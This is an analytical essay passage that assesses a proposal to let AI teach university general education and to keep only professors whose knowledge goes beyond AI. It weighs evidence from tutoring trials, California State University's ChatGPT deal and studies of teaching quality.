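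In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, Hamsa Bastani and colleagues tested how well students do on their own after practicing with AI. Nearly a thousand high school students in Turkey practiced mathematics after a teacher had reviewed the topic. One group used a tool similar to ordinary ChatGPT, another used an AI tutor that gave hints but not answers, and a third had only their books and notes. During practice, the ChatGPT group scored 48 percent higher than the group without AI, and the tutor group scored 127 percent higher. All the students then took an exam without AI. The ChatGPT group scored 17 percent lower than the students who had practiced without AI, while the tutor group did about as well as them.

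The better tutor prevented the harm but didn't produce a lasting gain. This result matters especially because Robbins prefers to move general education into high schools, where students would have both the state's tutor and the ordinary chatbots on their phones.

Both trials used GPT-4, a model from 2023. Current models make far fewer mistakes and can probably explain the material better, so the trials may understate how well AI could teach today. But better models won't necessarily fix what went wrong in Turkey. Students there seem to have used the chatbot as a crutch, and they would be more tempted to do so if it were always right.

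Reviews of the wider research are similarly mixed. Scientific American describes a 2025 review of 28 studies, with nearly 5,000 school pupils, which found that AI tutoring systems had generally positive effects but a negligible advantage over tutoring software without AI. Education Week (November 2026), in "Is AI Good or Bad for Learning? The Answer Isn't So Simple", reported on a Stanford review of 1,686 papers, only 52 of which could test cause and effect. The review found that students generally learned more when AI gave explanations or practice than when it did the work for them, but neither use helped consistently.

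None of these trials had AI teach a whole general education course by itself. A state could test such a course in one subject before signing a contract for all subjects. It would randomly assign students to the AI course or the existing asynchronous one, then give everyone the same supervised exam some months later.

### What introductory courses teach

Several of Robbins's readers think she has misidentified what general education courses are for. One argued that students learn to think like historians in an introductory history course, even if its content is familiar. An advanced seminar on a narrow topic might need less personal contact, the reader said, because its students already know how to work. On this view, departments are wrong to save their best teaching for majors, and Robbins's proposal would make that mistake permanent.

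Another reader argued more strongly that students in survey courses learn to think by discussing hard questions in a group and writing their own papers, not by reading alone or having AI write for them.

Robbins has conceded that classrooms may build judgment, but she replies that AI could transfer the knowledge more cheaply. This answers an objection about cost better than one about thinking. Her stronger answer is that good introductory classes often don't exist. The hair stylist had no seminar, and his instructors gave him no discussion and little feedback. For students like him, the alternative to an AI course is a discussion board full of posts written by ChatGPT.

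The readers' objection is strongest where small classes work well, because a legislature that bought one AI course for everybody would replace those classes along with the bad ones. One reader said the plan would become credible when Silicon Valley professionals sent their own children to AI general education centers.

Readers also pointed out that a student could paste the state AI's questions into a different chatbot and paste the answers back. The automated assessment would then certify a conversation between two machines. The AI course as described would therefore fail the Claude test, just as the asynchronous course does.

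Robbins gives at least part of an answer in *The Two-Minute Mile Problem*. She warns that some accelerated programs will be "credentialing theater" and says that universities will need their own placement tests, diagnostic assessments and portfolio reviews. She calls this a second-order problem, but it looks more like a first-order one for the general education plan, because without a supervised exam the state would be paying for credits that still prove nothing. Portfolio reviews wouldn't help much, since AI can write the portfolios too.

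### What California State did instead

CSU adopted AI on a large scale in 2025, but in a very different way from Robbins's roadmap. That February, it announced a partnership with the governor's office and companies including OpenAI, Nvidia and Alphabet, and said it would become the country's "first and largest AI-powered public university system" (Lincoln and Kenney, 2025, *CSU says its 'AI-powered university' is good for higher education*). CSU offered every student and employee ChatGPT Edu, a version for educational institutions. The conservative outlet The Patriot Post (2026) reports that CSU gave OpenAI the $17 million contract without competitive bidding.

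CSU has roughly 460,000 students, so the price is about $37 per student. This fits Robbins's claim that access to general knowledge has become very cheap. But CSU bought only access. It kept its courses, instructors and credit requirements, and gave everyone in those courses a tool that can do much of the assigned work. By the logic of the Claude test, this lowers the value of the existing credits without replacing them.

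The announcement came while CSU was proposing to cut $375 million from its budget. Sonoma State, where Robbins had been dean, had a $24 million deficit. In Current Affairs' *AI is Destroying the University and Learning Itself*, a CSU business professor describes colleagues who panicked about plagiarism and then rebranded themselves almost overnight as "AI-ready educators". An American Association of University Professors article on the initiative quotes a faculty member who thinks it is a bad idea to invest in what students use to cheat. It also cites press reports that OpenAI hoped to make CSU students lifelong customers, and that students at a summer AI camp compared the sessions to a timeshare presentation.

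CSU's spokeswoman defended the program in *How Cal State Became Ground Zero for the Fight over AI* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026), saying that access to the technology lets faculty and staff work together on solutions for students' education. Some professors told Mills Rodrigo that bringing AI into their classrooms had gone less smoothly than she suggested.

Robbins advises legislatures to contract with AI firms for courses that universities now teach, but her advice doesn't include a step for involving faculty, staff and students. In a spring 2026 post on what a university's head of AI should do, she wants all three groups involved before a university buys anything. She warns that signing a vendor contract and working backward to adoption produces faculty resistance and expensive tools that sit unused.

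## Choosing faculty by what they know beyond AI

If AI takes over general education, universities will have to decide which professors to keep. The procedure in *It's later than you think* starts with the memo, in which each professor states what they know that AGI doesn't. Professors must also describe any insights or abilities that go beyond an AGI system's, and say which students would pay to learn from them.

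Meanwhile, every dean audits the course catalog and asks what each course teaches that AGI can't replicate. Robbins expects the audit to eliminate most of the curriculum. She would keep three kinds of professor:

- researchers whose original work is ahead of AGI
- teachers of advanced equipment and difficult physical skills
- scholars who work on undiscovered sources, or whose interpretations go beyond AGI's

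Scientists would run laboratories and validate research proposals that AGI generates. Humanities scholars would work on things like untranslated manuscripts and new archaeological finds. Students would take research seminars, laboratory or studio sessions, and practicums in which they learn to test AGI's hypotheses.

### Where a cut of 60 to 70 percent would fall

General education alone can't account for Robbins's cut of 60 to 70 percent of faculty positions, because it makes up 23 to 33 percent of the credits in a degree. If teaching jobs are spread evenly over credits, abolishing general education would remove at most a third of those jobs. To reach her figure, universities would also have to cut 40 to 61 percent of the remaining jobs, mostly in lecture courses for the majors. Large general education lectures would raise that share because they employ few professors per student, and small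 writing classes would lower it because they employ more.

Robbins also wants seminars to replace the lectures, and smaller classes require more professors. Suppose each student takes 40 courses in classes of 30, and the audit removes 65 percent of the courses, leaving 14. If classes stay at 30, the university needs 65 percent fewer professors. If they shrink to 15, it needs only 30 percent fewer, and if they shrink to 10, it needs slightly more than before. With five students per teacher, as in the research apprenticeships in *The Two-Minute Mile Problem*, it needs more than twice as many as before.

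So Robbins can't have both small seminars and job cuts on this scale unless far fewer students go to university. She predicted in the same essay that most institutions would fail, which may explain how both could happen.

### The last mile

The remaining professors would teach the "last mile," the part of a subject that lies beyond what AI knows. Robbins puts this at 5 to 15 percent of a subject, but she didn't measure it. It's hard to see how anyone could, since nobody can say what complete knowledge of a subject like the French Revolution would include.

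Her examples are more helpful than the number. In a course on the French Revolution, AI supplies the events, the main figures and the standard interpretations. The professor talks about the local grievances she found in a village's parish records from 1789, and can describe what Marat's bath smelled like. The parish records are the better example, because AI has no access to records that nobody has scanned or written about. No living historian has smelled Marat's bath, so a professor who can describe it has read about it somewhere, and AI may have been trained on the same source.

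In a required course on the Civil War, one student cares about emancipation, another about a cannon invented by Louis Napoleon, and others about women's legal rights in the South or Civil War video games. The professor can't plan for this in a syllabus, so he picks readings for each student after meeting them. This sounds like a good course, but no historian works at the frontier of all four subjects. The professor needs to know where to look and to notice when a student is stuck or ready for something harder. A good generalist could do that, but the memo has no question about these skills.

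Robbins's own teaching fits the idea better. She told Kang that in a class on the Harlem Renaissance she might assign Marcus Christian, an obscure poet who, she says, influenced everybody in a hidden way. A student who works on Christian has to write a paper that AI can't.

Robbins would have departments and deans judge from a professor's scholarship whether the professor has this kind of knowledge. She asks legislatures to stop standardizing syllabi and to stop requiring universities to measure learning through standardized outcomes. She wants them to invest in last-mile teaching instead and trust professors who know their students. She also wants universities to stop organizing courses around credit hours and seat time.

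These requests follow from the theory, since a course that must match every other course in the state has little room for parish records. But they would leave the state with no outside check. Professors would be judging colleagues in their own department, with most of the department's jobs at stake.

### One invented memo

Suppose a historian at a regional public university teaches three sections of the American history survey and one seminar each term. In ten years of studying a cannery town, she has recorded interviews with 60 retired workers and found the company's payrolls in uncataloged boxes. She thinks a famous strike there began over housing, while other historians blame low wages.

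She can easily say what she knows that AI doesn't. The boxes and tapes are offline, and the dean can ask a chatbot about the strike and see that it repeats the story about wages. Her claim to special insight is weaker, because her advantage is mostly access to the boxes. A model that had the payrolls might reach the same conclusion in an afternoon.

She then has to say who would pay for the seminar. Perhaps 12 students a term would take it, some of them future teachers from the area. If each seat brings in $1,000 and a course costs $30,000 to teach, as in the earlier example of lectures and seminars, it would bring in $12,000 and lose $18,000.

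The historian has passed the memo test, but the dean's audit then removes three of her four courses because they are survey sections, which AI can teach. A colleague who teaches the survey superbly but does no research fails both tests. The university is left with one historian, who teaches one course at a loss. Public money could cover the loss, and Robbins wants states to invest in this kind of teaching, but she doesn't say how much it would cost.

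The loss would be smaller if more students wanted the seminar. A professor who teaches public choice doubts that they would, writing in *Bass-Ackwards*, a post on the economics blog Kids Prefer Cheese, that even if Robbins beats AI on the African American sonnet, "literally no one cares". Kang asked Robbins more politely whether her model leads to obscurity, and she said she would call it "specialization".

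### A boundary that moves

A memo could also go out of date quickly. In February 2025, a mathematician could have written that she proves theorems AI can't, but AI has since solved major open problems in mathematics. By the time the sociologist of science Harry Collins published *LLMs can't do frontier science because they can't invent new language*, OpenAI had reported that one of its models had solved the Navier-Stokes problem, a Millennium Prize Problem about the equations of fluid flow.

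AI has also become very good at reviewing research. In *AI Article Review 'Better Than Humans at Their Best'*, Jones (2026) describes a study by Gary King and Steven Worthington of Harvard. They took 134 reviews of 124 scholarly papers, all written by paid experts, and had Claude Opus write a matching review for each. A different model, GPT-5.5, picked the AI review in every pair. Three former journal editors judged ten random pairs and preferred the AI review 87 percent of the time. That would be 26 of 30 judgments if each editor judged every pair, which is a small sample. King runs the service that commissioned the human reviews, and had expected the study to show that those reviews were worth paying for.

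These results weaken the case for professors whose memos rest on ability. The cannery historian is safer than the mathematician, because even a very capable model can't work out what is in boxes it has never had access to. Laboratory scientists may also be fairly safe. *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (Gamble, 2026) reports on a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech that included a survey of 637 American and British researchers. They said AI saved them about seven hours a week, but nearly half had a growing backlog of untested hypotheses. If AI produces ideas faster than people can test them, a professor with a laboratory becomes more useful.

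In November 2026, Robbins revised her view of what lies beyond AI. She argued in *Universities Need to be Bolder* that models answer questions people have already posed, but don't pose questions for which there is no evidence yet. People had already posed the mathematics problems, for example. Even an agent that runs for days needs somebody to give it a question and write the test for when it has finished. She concedes that AI is terrific at checking, and that universities can't justify their cost by offering checking alone.

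Robbins describes, for example, asking Claude Fable 5.2 for something nobody was looking for. It suggested examining the fibers in centuries-old rag paper for evidence about trade routes, but she found that scholars had already raised that question. When she pushed for something stranger, she got conjectures about vanished diseases and traditions, and then requests for evidence.

Corpus selection is one of twenty mechanisms that Robbins thinks inhibit discovery. Before training a model, engineers choose which texts to include, and since 2024 they have used earlier models to score texts for "educational value". This filter could easily drop a strange pamphlet or a parish register. That explains why a model lacks some knowledge, but not why it can't produce a new question. A historian can also always give the model the missing register.

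Tokenization, another item on her list, looks weaker. Engineers build a model's vocabulary by merging the most frequent sequences of characters, so a common word usually becomes one unit and a rare word several. The model can still write any word, including one it has just made up, so it's hard to see how tokenization would stop it from posing a question.

She makes a better argument in a companion essay, *Thinking Inside the Box* (2026), about reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for answers that score well. People have to set the scoring criteria in advance, so the model learns to give answers they already know how to recognize. She cites work by Robert Kirk and colleagues, who found that training on human feedback made a model's responses less diverse. She also cites an experiment in which researchers used reinforcement learning to train a model to generate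 research ideas. The average idea improved, but fewer were great.

The best direct evidence on AI's scientific imagination supports part of her case. In *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, Evans (2026) had 6,749 scientists rate ideas that AI generated from their own recent papers. No model spontaneously proposed a null hypothesis (that a suspected effect doesn't exist), which human scientists do more freely. But reasoning models explored a wider range of hypotheses than other models. Developers generally use a lot of reinforcement learning to make reasoning models, so this result doesn't fit Robbins's impression that models become more conservative as they improve.

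Evans also found that models did worst in fields with many competing approaches, where researchers need to interpret things in context. He found that senior social scientists were right to be skeptical. Robbins told Kang nearly the opposite, that social science is disappearing because AI can do it.

The scientists preferred ideas that resembled their own, and cared more about whether an idea was probably true than about whether it was new. Under Robbins's procedure, people like them would judge the memos.

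Her reply also makes the memo much harder to write. A professor can list things she knows, but she can't list a question that nobody has thought of, and a dean couldn't evaluate it if she did. Most professors never ask such a question, so universities that applied this test would have to cut far more than 60 to 70 percent of their faculty. Collins offers an easier standard. He argues that computers do well in closed spaces with clean data or fixed rules, while science depends on a community that invents language for problems nobody foresaw. Any working member of that community would qualify, even one who asks ordinary questions.

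### What happens when a professor publishes

The cannery historian's advantage lasts only until her book comes out and models train on it. A reader of *Last Mile Education* pointed out that if experts posted their last-mile knowledge online, every student with AI would have it within a few years.

Robbins's best answer is that a finished text leaves out most of the thinking. Robbins calls books the "fossil record of reasoning" in *What escapes containment is less valuable*. From the historian's book, a model can report that the strike began over housing, but not which explanations she tried and dropped, or what she would look for in the next box. Students could learn that from her in a seminar.

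Departments and deans are supposed to judge expertise from scholarship. A historian has to publish to prove that she knows something AI doesn't, but once she publishes, AI can learn it. If she keeps her findings to herself, the dean has to take her word for them. To stay employed, she has to keep producing new findings, which is difficult for someone teaching four courses a term at a regional university.

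Experts can also give knowledge away by using AI. In April 2026, Robbins asked Claude about a report from the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, which proposed new university programs in civics. Claude replied that scholars in Black studies had been asking the report's main questions all along. When she asked why the report left them out, Claude answered that the field is named for a people rather than for its questions, so anyone searching by question would miss it.

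Robbins agreed with Claude and developed the argument in her own post. The interpretation was in her area of expertise, and she would normally expect it to come from a scholar. She thought Claude might have known some of the background because she had been giving it her readings for a year. Still, she was the one who thought to ask, and she now recommends roughly that division of labor.

### Whether specialists are good teachers

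Robbins would choose professors for what they know, which may have little to do with how well they teach. Figlio, Schapiro and Soter (2013) studied first-term students at Northwestern University in *Are Tenure Track Professors Better Teachers?*, measuring lasting learning by how the students did in their next class in the same subject. Students learned more in introductory courses from teachers off the tenure track than from tenured and tenure-track professors, and the difference was largest for average and weaker students.

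This doesn't mean research makes people bad at teaching. Many of the teachers off the tenure track were full-time and had taught at Northwestern for years. According to Conversable Economist's *Measuring Teaching Quality in Higher Education* (2021), they did better on average mainly because a group of tenured professors were terrible with first-year students. A university can decline to renew a terrible teacher's contract, but it can't easily remove one who has tenure.

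In Education Next's *Are Great Teachers Poor Scholars?*, two of the same researchers then compared teaching and research directly among 170 tenured Northwestern professors. They measured teaching by students' later grades and by how many students the professor drew into the major, and research by citations and major honors. Neither measure of teaching was related to either measure of research. A professor at the 75th percentile for raising later grades was only one percentage point less likely to have won recognition for research than one at the 25th.

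If that holds elsewhere, choosing professors by the memo would be more or less random with respect to teaching quality. Robbins estimates that outside the very elite private universities, perhaps 25 percent of teaching is good and 5 percent excellent. If 35 percent of professors pass the memo, 30 percent are good or excellent teachers, and the two are unrelated, only about 10 percent of professors are both.

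Robbins can reply that Northwestern is an unusual university and that the study covered the wrong courses. She wants specialists to teach advanced seminars, and the Northwestern researchers admit that some professors who teach freshmen badly may do better in advanced courses. That's a fair reply, but it depends on AI teaching the freshmen well. The teachers who helped Northwestern's weaker students most are also the most likely to fail the memo.

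In a 2025 essay on teaching quality, Robbins argued that universities can survive only by offering the "heroic" 25 percent of teachers who give students mentorship and complex criticism and hold them accountable. This test differs from the memo's and would keep different people. She complains that there is no good data for applying it, partly because student evaluations measure satisfaction. Yet in *Last Mile Education* she lists course evaluations among the ways a dean can learn whether professors know their students.

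Downes (2025) doubts that better data would help Robbins. He argues that if universities could measure good teaching, AI companies could optimize for it. That doesn't quite follow, since measuring something doesn't guarantee that AI can do it. The philosopher Justin Weinberg raises a more practical worry in *The Dangers of Data on Teaching in Higher Education*, published on Daily Nous. He expects politicians to demand standardized tests and professors to teach to them, as schoolteachers already do. Robbins replied that she had wanted to start a conversation and wasn't necessarily asking for more metrics. But a dean about to fire most of the faculty needs some way to identify the good teachers.

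The author at Kids Prefer Cheese would drop the knowledge test. He doubts that he knows more about public choice than AI does, and doesn't think it matters. His students write their exams on paper in the classroom and answer questions on the spot, and attendance counts for 20 percent of the grade. He sees his job as making them do the work that AI would otherwise do for them. Robbins told him she had no gripe with this. She said she was committed to showing students that there is an edge of knowledge and that they can reach it.

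Kang wondered whether freshmen could reach the edge of knowledge, remembering that he had been completely unprepared for an upper-level religion course in his first year. Robbins answered that students will arrive with a different baseline because so much of their course content already comes from ChatGPT or Claude. She said the only thing that works is to get to the edge quickly.

But a student can get an explanation from ChatGPT without understanding it. The trials of AI tutoring give little reason to assume that most students will learn the basics this way. The cannery historian could start her seminar with a supervised test on the period, but some students would fail it, and her colleague who taught the survey would no longer be there to help them.
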